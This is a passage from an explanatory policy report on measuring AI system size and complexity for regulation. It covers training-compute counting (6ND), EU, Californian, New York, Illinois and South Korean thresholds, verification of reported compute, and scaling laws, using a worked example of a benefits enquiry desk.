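# Measuring the size and complexity of AI systems for governance and risk assessment

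## What would a measure of size or complexity have to capture to help govern AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for software that does work people associate with human judgement, such as answering questions, sorting applications or writing text. These programs are built in very different ways. A rules-based system follows rules that people wrote, such as a decision table or the if-then statements of an expert system. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Its developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then usually train it further to follow instructions. The rules an LLM follows are not written by anyone and are hard to work out from its parameters.

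Regulators and auditors cannot examine every AI system with equal care. They have to choose which ones need closer review, and a number makes that choice easier. Regulators in other fields already use numbers this way. US law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision, and the EU does the same for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such cutoffs thresholds. For AI, lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

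Size and complexity are appealing things to measure because larger and more intricate systems are harder to understand and can do more, so presumably they can go wrong in more ways. This intuition may well be right, but a law cannot be based on it until someone decides what the measure is for and what "complex" means.

### What governance needs a number for

The most familiar use of such a measure is to decide which systems a rule covers. The measure has to work for every candidate, including systems the regulator has never heard of, so it must be easy to obtain. Easily obtained measures lead to errors in both directions. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on controls against the weaponisation of AI, argues that a threshold on a single quantity such as compute misses harmful systems that fall below it and includes large systems that have no way of being used as weapons.

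Once a system is in scope, someone must decide how closely to examine it. Bank supervisors have long made such decisions about the statistical models banks use for lending and trading. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US agencies state that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity and that the rigour of testing should match its complexity and importance, but they give no unit of complexity. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, also wants enhanced scrutiny for the most critical or complex models. Its *Model Risk Management* guideline, which takes effect in May 2027, lists complexity as a qualitative factor, alongside business purpose and customer impact. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority goes a little further in its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), under which a bank should at least consider a metric of model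 complexity. When banks objected that the draft named too many factors, the Authority let each bank choose the relevant ones.

The Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, wrote its *System Complexity and Interpretability Assessment* (2026) for police, courts and prisons. It has five questions. Can you trace each step to the output? Does the same input always give the same output? Are the inputs all structured data, with no free text or images? Can you fully validate the system before deployment? Is its logic fixed? A "yes" points to lower complexity and ordinary quality assurance, while a "no" points to higher complexity, independent technical validation and continued checks after deployment.

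Assessments also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit conclusion that was accurate when made may mislead within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Auditors would like a number that changes whenever the system changes in a way that matters. The EU already uses one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For high-risk systems, the Act uses a verbal standard instead. Under Recital 128, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, makes the system a new one that needs a new assessment. Gradual change is difficult for either approach. The Prudential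 Regulation Authority is concerned about models that recalibrate themselves, because a series of immaterial changes can add up to a material one that nobody has tested.

A measure can also be used to compare systems. A ministry with forty AI systems and two auditors, for example, wants to know which to audit first. For this purpose, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, consider a metric that applies across types of model, such as decision trees and neural networks, inherently more useful than one that works for only one type.

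Setting scope, detecting change and comparing systems can each use a different measure, and it seems doubtful that one number could serve all three purposes. A crude figure is enough to decide which systems a rule covers if a closer examination follows. To detect change, an auditor needs a figure that is sensitive to small differences within one system, even if it means little for other systems. A figure used for comparison has to mean the same thing across systems, and its sensitivity to small differences within one system matters much less.

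### An enquiry desk, built twice

Suppose a benefits office runs an online enquiry desk. A claimant picks a question from a fixed menu of 500, such as "Can I claim while I am studying?", and receives a written answer.

The office builds two versions of the desk. The first is a table with 500 rows, each holding a question and an answer that a caseworker wrote. The program finds the row for the chosen question and prints the answer. The second is an LLM with 8 billion parameters, which receives the text of the question and generates a reply token by token. Its developers trained it on the caseworkers' answers and set it to always pick the most probable next token. For each of the 500 questions, it returns exactly the text in the table, so a claimant can't tell which version is running.

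The two systems have little in common internally. If the table's 500 answers average 100 words each, they total 50,000 words, or about 300 kilobytes. The model's eight billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up 16 gigabytes, roughly 50,000 times as much.

### Four things "complexity" can mean

How complex is this desk? The answer depends on which of at least four ideas the speaker has in mind.

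In computational complexity theory, complexity is the difficulty of a problem. Theorists study how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input, whatever program is used. For example, any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing pairs needs at least on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons in the worst case. This difficulty is a property of the problem, so it is the same for any two systems that solve it. The desk's problem, matching one of 500 known questions to its answer, is trivial even when an LLM solves it.

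People also call a system complex when it takes a lot of resources to build or run. These resources include parameters, money, energy, and above all compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a week at its rated speed. Training compute is the total used to train a model, and inference compute is what the finished model uses to produce answers. Both are properties of a system, so a wasteful system scores high on them however easy its task. To answer one question, the table needs a lookup, while the LLM needs billions of arithmetic steps per token.

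Software engineers usually use "complexity" to mean the structure of the code. The best-known measure, cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through a program, so every additional branch raises it. This too is a property of a system, or more exactly of one implementation. In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from difficulty, using the example of prompts, the written instructions that an LLM receives. A prompt that demands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis poses a very hard problem but has almost no structure. A prompt full of conditions and instructions about tools may be easy for the model to carry out but hard for the developers who maintain it to follow.

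The last idea, description length, comes from information theory. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest available description that reproduces a thing. The definition is limited to available descriptions because no general procedure can find the shortest possible one. A million alternating zeros and ones have a short description, but the record of a million coin tosses has none much shorter than itself. Description length can be a property of a problem or of a system, depending on what one describes. The desk's behaviour is a list of 500 questions with their answers, and its description length is the same for both versions, at most a few hundred kilobytes. A description of the system that produces the behaviour, including its parameters, will very likely be thousands of times longer for the LLM than for the table.

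The same desk can therefore be trivial, enormous or somewhere in between, depending on the measure. *Measures of size and complexity* reproduces a passage from *Complexity: A Guided Tour* in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell takes the diversity of proposed measures as a sign that complexity has many interacting dimensions and probably does not fit on one scale. But a regulator only needs a measure that tracks what the rule is meant to control, not the true measure of complexity.

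### Proxies, validity and reliability

Every measure of size or complexity in AI governance is a proxy for risk, usually several steps removed from it. A proxy is a quantity that people measure because they expect it to track another that is harder to measure. Bank supervision uses one too. A large balance sheet does no harm in itself, but it attracts supervision because the failure of a large bank would probably do more damage. Some other regulated quantities are the hazard itself. For example, US law limits lead, which poisons children, to 100 parts per million in the accessible parts of children's products. Bommasani and colleagues caution that thresholds necessarily centre on what regulators can measure, even where they cannot fully measure the underlying risk.

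A proxy is valid if it tracks the thing it stands for, and whether it does depends on the purpose. An AI developer's head count is a reasonable guide to how much paperwork the firm can handle, so it suits an exemption for small businesses. But it is a poor guide to risk, since firms with few employees have built some of the most influential models. Piorkowski and colleagues also require that a difference between two scores correspond to a meaningful difference in risk, and that a system's score improve when the system improves on the dimension being measured.

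A measure can also look valid because it tracks something simpler. Xu and colleagues checked 52 complexity metrics against maintenance records for software that uses LLMs, and 42 of them lost their predictive value once the amount of code was held constant, because they had been measuring length. Even the other ten predict trouble for developers, which is different from harm to the public.

A measure is reliable if two assessors who apply it to the same system get the same number. Where a metric involves chance, Piorkowski and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement and reporting the average and spread, so that nobody mistakes noise for a change in the system. Reliability isn't sufficient, since auditors would also agree on measures unrelated to risk, such as the number of letters in a product's name. But a legal rule will fail if its measure is unreliable, and existing complexity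 ratings seem weak in this respect. If each British bank selects its own factors, two banks can in good faith give different ratings to the same purchased model. The Council on Criminal Justice's questionnaire allows the answer "partially", which leaves much to the respondent's judgment.

Metrics that predict risk better tend to cost more to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes this trade-off and urges the conference, a leading one in machine learning, to settle such questions. It also reports that researchers disagree about compute. Some defend it, some reject it as a poor proxy for risk, and some would accept it only in combination with closer proxies. Heim and Koessler defend it, though they call it a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for the harm it might cause. They argue that a cheap measure available early is good enough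 to decide who warrants further scrutiny.

### Boundary measures and internal measures

What an assessor can measure depends on their access to the system. A boundary measure uses only what enters and leaves a system, or what its users require of it. The standard example is functional size, the amount of functionality that software gives its users. COSMIC (2024), the organisation behind one method of counting functional size, presents the method as independent of technology and programming language. Internal measures, such as parameter counts, training compute and cyclomatic complexity, depend on how a system is built or how it runs.

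In practice, external and internal measures differ in how much access they require. Piorkowski and colleagues compare the outside assessor to a home inspector, who examines a finished house without knowing much about how the builders worked. Organisations that buy software often have no records from the vendor and no developers to question. Internal measures need more cooperation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to see model internals, training processes and the allocation of compute, under arrangements that protect trade secrets. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) count such access and the ability to verify developers' claims among the things governance needs, and list unsolved technical problems in both areas.

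Boundary measures give the same score to systems with the same inputs, outputs and requirements, so the table and the LLM score equally. This suits a buyer who wants to know how much functionality the money bought, but it is less helpful to an auditor who needs to detect change. If the office's supplier replaced the table with the LLM without announcing it, the score would stay the same, even though Recital 128 gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that can call for a new assessment.

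### Six tests

Published lists of what makes a good regulatory metric overlap a good deal. Combining the lists from Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues, and Piorkowski and colleagues gives five tests for any candidate measure. This report adds a sixth to cover cases like the enquiry desk.

1. An assessor can obtain the number before harm occurs. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, because they need the figure for their budgets. Results of capability tests exist only after development, and the effects on the public only after release.
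2. It gives repeatable results. The same system gets the same number from different assessors, under a method that they have agreed in advance.
3. It compares unlike systems. A parameter count fails here, since a decision table has no parameters in this sense.
4. It tracks potential harm. No measure of the system alone can do this completely. The Federal Reserve guidance notes that similar models at two banks may present different risks, and that a sound model becomes dangerous when somebody misuses it.
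5. It resists manipulation. Ideally a developer cannot lower the score without also lowering the risk. It also matters who reports the number.
6. It registers differences in how a system produces its outputs.

The literature suggests that regulators could do more to guard against manipulation than they do now. Heim and Koessler see it as an advantage of training compute that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out computing capacity, could confirm a developer's figure. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which surveys three jurisdictions, found that all three rely on developers' reports, with no independent technical check of whether the figures are accurate or whether developers disclosed every training run. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with an earlier AI rule in New York, which let firms decide for themselves whether it applied to them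 and saw little compliance.

The tests also conflict with one another. The best evidence of harm arrives after deployment, too late to satisfy the first test. A measure that can place a table and a neural network on one scale may do so by ignoring everything that distinguishes them, which is how boundary measures pass the third test but fail the sixth.

That sixth test is the addition. An assessor should care which program is running because the two differ in what they could output beyond today's 500 answers and in how they are maintained, even though a claimant given wrong advice about housing costs loses the same money either way. A caseworker can read the whole table in an afternoon and know everything that version can output. She can also put all 500 questions to the LLM and read the replies, but she learns little from them about what else the model would produce. If the office adds a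 free-text box, or an intruder finds a way round the menu, the table has no row for question 501, whereas the LLM will generate some answer, possibly a confident and false one. When a benefit rate changes, a clerk edits only the affected rows of the table. Retraining the LLM changes parameters that all of its answers share, so somebody has to check all 500 again.

Existing guidance captures these differences only in part. If the desk belonged to an American bank, the Federal Reserve guidance would cover neither version, because its definition of a model excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them, and a footnote excludes generative AI as too new and fast-moving. The Council on Criminal Justice questionnaire works slightly better. For the table, the answer to all five questions is clearly yes. For the LLM, the answer is no on whether the steps to an output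 can be traced. But the LLM always gives the same output for the same input, it accepts only menu choices, its parameters stay fixed until somebody retrains it, and an assessor who has run all 500 questions might well say that validation is complete. On that generous reading, a 300-kilobyte table and a neural network with 8 billion parameters differ on only one of the five answers.

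## How is training compute counted, and which laws use it?

Training compute separates the two versions of the enquiry desk at once. Nobody trained the table, so its training compute is zero. If the LLM's developers trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of that size, the figure is about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Engineers get such figures from a short formula:

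training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

They often write it as 6*ND*, with *N* for the parameters and *D* for the tokens.

### Where the 6 comes from

Nearly all the parameters of an LLM are weights, the entries of large matrices. To process a token, the computer turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. For each weight, the computer does two operations: it multiplies the weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. A model with *N* parameters therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP to process one token and predict the next. The finished model needs the same amount of computation per token to answer questions, about 16 billion FLOP for the desk's LLM.

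Training adds a second, backward pass. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the matrices to find how each weight contributed to the error. At each matrix it makes two calculations. One finds how the matrix's inputs affected the error, which the computer needs to continue to the previous matrix. The other finds how the weights affected the error, which it needs to adjust them. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass takes 4*N* operations per token. The two passes together take 6*N* per token, or 6*ND* for the whole run.

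The formula leaves out some smaller parts of the computation. One is attention, the step in which an LLM compares the tokens in a passage with one another. Attention adds little compute for short passages but can add a substantial amount for very long ones. Adjusting the weights adds very little, because it happens only once for each large batch of tokens. *D* counts a token every time the model processes it, so two passes through the same text count double.

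Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is 20% above the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" and about an eighth of the threshold that three American states use.

Many recent models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a small part of the network picks a few blocks of weights (the "experts") to process each token. The other blocks are not used for that token, so *N* has to be the number of parameters active per token. If the 200-billion-parameter model activates 20 billion for each token, its training compute falls to 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well below the EU line, although it takes up as much disk space as before. Someone who knows only the total number of parameters can therefore work out a rough ceiling on training compute but not the actual figure.

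### Counting from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware. An assessor multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the rated speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

The Nvidia A100 has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it does about 125 trillion useful operations per second. Ten thousand A100s running at that rate would need about 111 days, or 26.7 million chip-hours, to reach 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

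An outsider who knows the chip-hours must still estimate the utilisation. At 30% instead of 40%, the same 26.7 million chip-hours yield only 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which puts the model below the EU line. The total also depends on whether repeated calculations count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The chips then perform about 8*N* operations per token instead of 6*N*, so a count taken from the chips would be about a third higher than the formula's result.

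No official method settles such questions for every law. Heim and Koessler suggest following the guidance of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They don't think the details are critical, since the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote. That seems right for models far above or below a legal threshold, but the details determine which duties apply to a model close to one.

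### What belongs in the total

Published estimates usually count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, notes that this excludes earlier test runs and everything after pre-training. The laws count more. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes all computation used to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The three state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

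The difference can matter. Suppose a developer trains a 200-billion-parameter model, with all parameters active, on 7.5 trillion tokens and also does the other work listed in this table.

| Work | FLOP | EU Recital 111 | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run, 7.5 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Included | Included |
| Synthetic data: an earlier model of the same size writes 1 trillion of those tokens | 0.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Included | No mention |
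| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 500 billion tokens of attempted solutions and trains on them | 0.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Included, by its general wording | Included |
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 0.01 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Included | Included |
| A first attempt at pre-training, abandoned after 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Unclear | No mention |

Pre-training alone comes to 9.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Adding the items listed in the state laws brings the total to 9.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Synthetic data, which only the EU recital mentions, raises it to 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over the EU threshold. Including the abandoned run would raise it to 1.14 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

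Generating a token takes only a forward pass, so synthetic data takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. If the developer discards most of the attempts, generating them can take more compute than training, and a 6*ND* estimate that counts only the training tokens omits that compute.

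Failed runs are the hardest to classify. An abandoned run contributes nothing to the final model unless the developer restarts from a saved copy. Calculating 6*ND* for the final run omits the abandoned one, while counting chip-hours includes it unless someone subtracts it. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) quotes the European Commission's definition of a "large pre-training run", under which smaller experimental runs may come before the large one. This suggests that small experiments are separate, but it doesn't settle how to treat a full-size run that failed halfway.

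Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the scaling laws linking compute to performance describe pre-training, and that nobody could keep a total that included fine-tuning up to date, because downstream companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. They also estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. These 2024 figures are probably out of date, because developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Counting operations would not capture these gains, because the improvements require so few operations.

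Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes training compute even harder to count. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters generated all of those tokens, generating them took another 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Under Recital 111, this seems to count as synthetic data generation, which would put the small model over the EU threshold. But the recital's examples don't settle whether the compute still counts if another company ran the teacher. The state laws don't mention compute used to generate training data, and neither they nor the EU rules clearly count the compute used to train the teacher. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025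 covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million. The current text has no such clause.

### The lines in law

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10<sup>25</sup> | In force | European Commission, by delegated act |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | 10<sup>23</sup> | In use, not binding | European Commission |
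| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force | State legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties 2028 | State legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | In force | Government, by presidential decree |

All of these thresholds concern training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU Act with an earlier American order and a British code of practice and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute. The definitions in the three state laws don't mention inference compute.

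### The European Union

The lower EU threshold helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion of training compute above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP with no condition on the type of output, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model with a narrow purpose, such as transcribing speech, isn't general-purpose even if its compute is above the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains.

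The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The enquiry desk's LLM was trained with 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold, and it generates text. The fixed menu of 500 questions probably makes no difference, because the indicator applies to the model and the menu is part of the system built around it.

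Suppose the desk's supplier took another company's model and fine-tuned it on the caseworkers' answers. The guidelines' one-third rule then determines whether the supplier becomes a provider too. The threshold is a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The 50,000 words of answers are about 70,000 tokens, and even a hundred passes through them would take only 3.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/700,000 of the threshold. The supplier therefore wouldn't become a provider under this test, even though its fine-tuning changes everything a claimant will read.

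The modifier often can't know how much compute the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fallback. For a model with systemic risk, the modifier uses a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10<sup>23</sup>. The desk's supplier would be far below that figure as well. The one-third rule is only indicative, since what matters is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

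The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Freshfields notes that this can mean notifying before training ends, so a developer has to estimate the compute in advance. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

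A provider whose model exceeds the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold can contest the presumption that it poses systemic risk. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

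To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting the number automatically. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The figure was still 10<sup>25</sup> when Ansari surveyed the rules in September 2026, after amendments to other parts of the Act had taken effect in July. The Commission published its original guidelines on 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18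 July 2026 as the date of guidelines on the same subject. The later date may be a mistake, or it may refer to a new version.

### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (2025) set the template that the American state laws share. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations closes a small loophole, since some chips can do part of the work in whole numbers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute.

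The law then applies a second test. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue doesn't measure anything about the model. The legislature's findings say it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but they also acknowledge that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

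Every frontier developer in California must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. They must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

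Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, review it every year, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from using their models internally.

The revenue test also affects enforcement. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had $50 million in revenue last year would have to publish the transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalty clause, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, covers only large frontier developers. The corresponding clauses in New York and Illinois are restricted in the same way. The start-up's employees could still sue under California's whistleblower provisions, which bind all frontier developers.

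New York adopted this template by amending its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under the version the governor signed in December 2025, a developer was "large" if it had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the governor had made her signature conditional on changes, and she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced the compute spending test with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

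The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still differs from California's law in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

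Illinois added outside audits in a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year from 2028 to check whether it complies with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see the unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. The legislature's website shows the threshold in the definition of a frontier model as "1026" operations because the page has lost the superscript. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the intended 10<sup>26</sup>.

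In all three states an agency can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to enact it. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027 and new ones every year after that. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the determination is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. New York's office must include any recommended updates in its annual reports from 2028, and the Illinois agency must do the same from 2029. New York's office can also write rules to implement the law and can require further reporting, but the law gives it no express power to change the 10<sup>26</sup> figure.

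For now, the state compute thresholds affect very few companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted only a handful of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in mid-2026, though it cites projections of about 30 by 2027. The firm reads the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the developer is based.

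### South Korea and the revoked American order

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, so the government can revise it without a new statute. The decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of cumulative training compute. An operator whose system is above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

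The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> comes from US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model above that threshold. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A separate reporting rule covered large computing clusters, regardless of their use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any of the three states had enacted its law.

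### Checking a reported figure

California's law doesn't require a developer to report its training compute in either its transparency report or its risk framework, even though that figure determines whether the law applies. The New York and Illinois disclosure statements must identify the developer, its owners and its contacts, but both laws let the agency ask for more, which could include compute. The Illinois audits won't catch a company that wrongly places itself below 10<sup>26</sup>, because only companies that accept they are above it will hire an auditor. The EU is better placed to check this figure, because Annex XI of the AI Act includes training compute and training time in the technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. A provider that notifies the Commission also has to show that its model meets the condition.

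A regulator with some data can check one method of counting against the other. Suppose a developer reports 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and its cloud bills show 26.7 million A100 hours. At full rated speed, those hours could have produced 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the report implies a utilisation of 10%, which is low enough to need an explanation. The developer may have run its chips inefficiently, used them for other work, or left something out of its report. A report of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would imply 30%, which is unremarkable, and the regulator would need the number of active parameters and training tokens to check it further.

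Cloud companies already hold most of the data for such a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says they record details for billing including chip types, chip-hours, network layout and power draw, and rates this source as usable today. But each company has data only on its own customers, and a developer can split its work between several clouds or use its own data centre. In one study, software that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such software works when a developer disguises the training.

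Electricity use is harder to hide. At about 400 watts each, the 10,000 A100s in the earlier example would draw 4 megawatts for 111 days, not counting cooling. Power readings can show that a large cluster is running, but on their own they can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and there are no published error rates for detecting training this way.

Counting operations on the chip itself would avoid most of this inference. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that do this. But such counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware, so they work better for monitoring companies that cooperate than those that try to evade oversight. Tamper-resistant meters are still at the research stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it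 would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

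## Does training compute track what a model can do and the harm it can cause?

Even if regulators had an accurate count of every model's training compute, they could use it to judge risk only if models trained with more compute can do more, and models that can do more are more dangerous. Researchers have argued about both assumptions since the first compute thresholds appeared in 2023. Most of the new evidence is about whether models trained with more compute can do more.

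### The argument for compute

Heim and Koessler make a full case that training compute tracks capability and risk. Models with more training compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. Greater capability brings risk in two ways. Many abilities, such as finding security holes in software, are useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. People also use a capable model more widely and rely on it more heavily, so more goes wrong when it fails.

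Training compute also has practical advantages as a measure. It is inexpensive to measure and available early. It is also hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, at least if its methods stay the same. Training costs rise with compute, so small developers that can't afford a huge training run stay below the threshold and avoid the paperwork without needing an exemption.

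Heim and Koessler give training compute a limited role, and most AI rules in their scheme don't depend on it. They accept that some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and that some trained with little are dangerous. They want regulators to use a compute threshold to determine which developers must notify them and evaluate their models, then use the evaluations to determine which safeguards are necessary. A regulator could require precautions at the threshold, but would have to be able to lift them if they proved unnecessary.

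### What scaling laws predict

The first step of the argument rests on scaling laws. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the results. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula:

loss ≈ *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

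The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and *N* and *D* again stand for parameters and training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is not fully predictable. The other four letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and tokens, the formula implies that ten times more compute, the difference between the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and California's 10<sup>26</sup>, cuts the removable part of the loss by roughly 30%.

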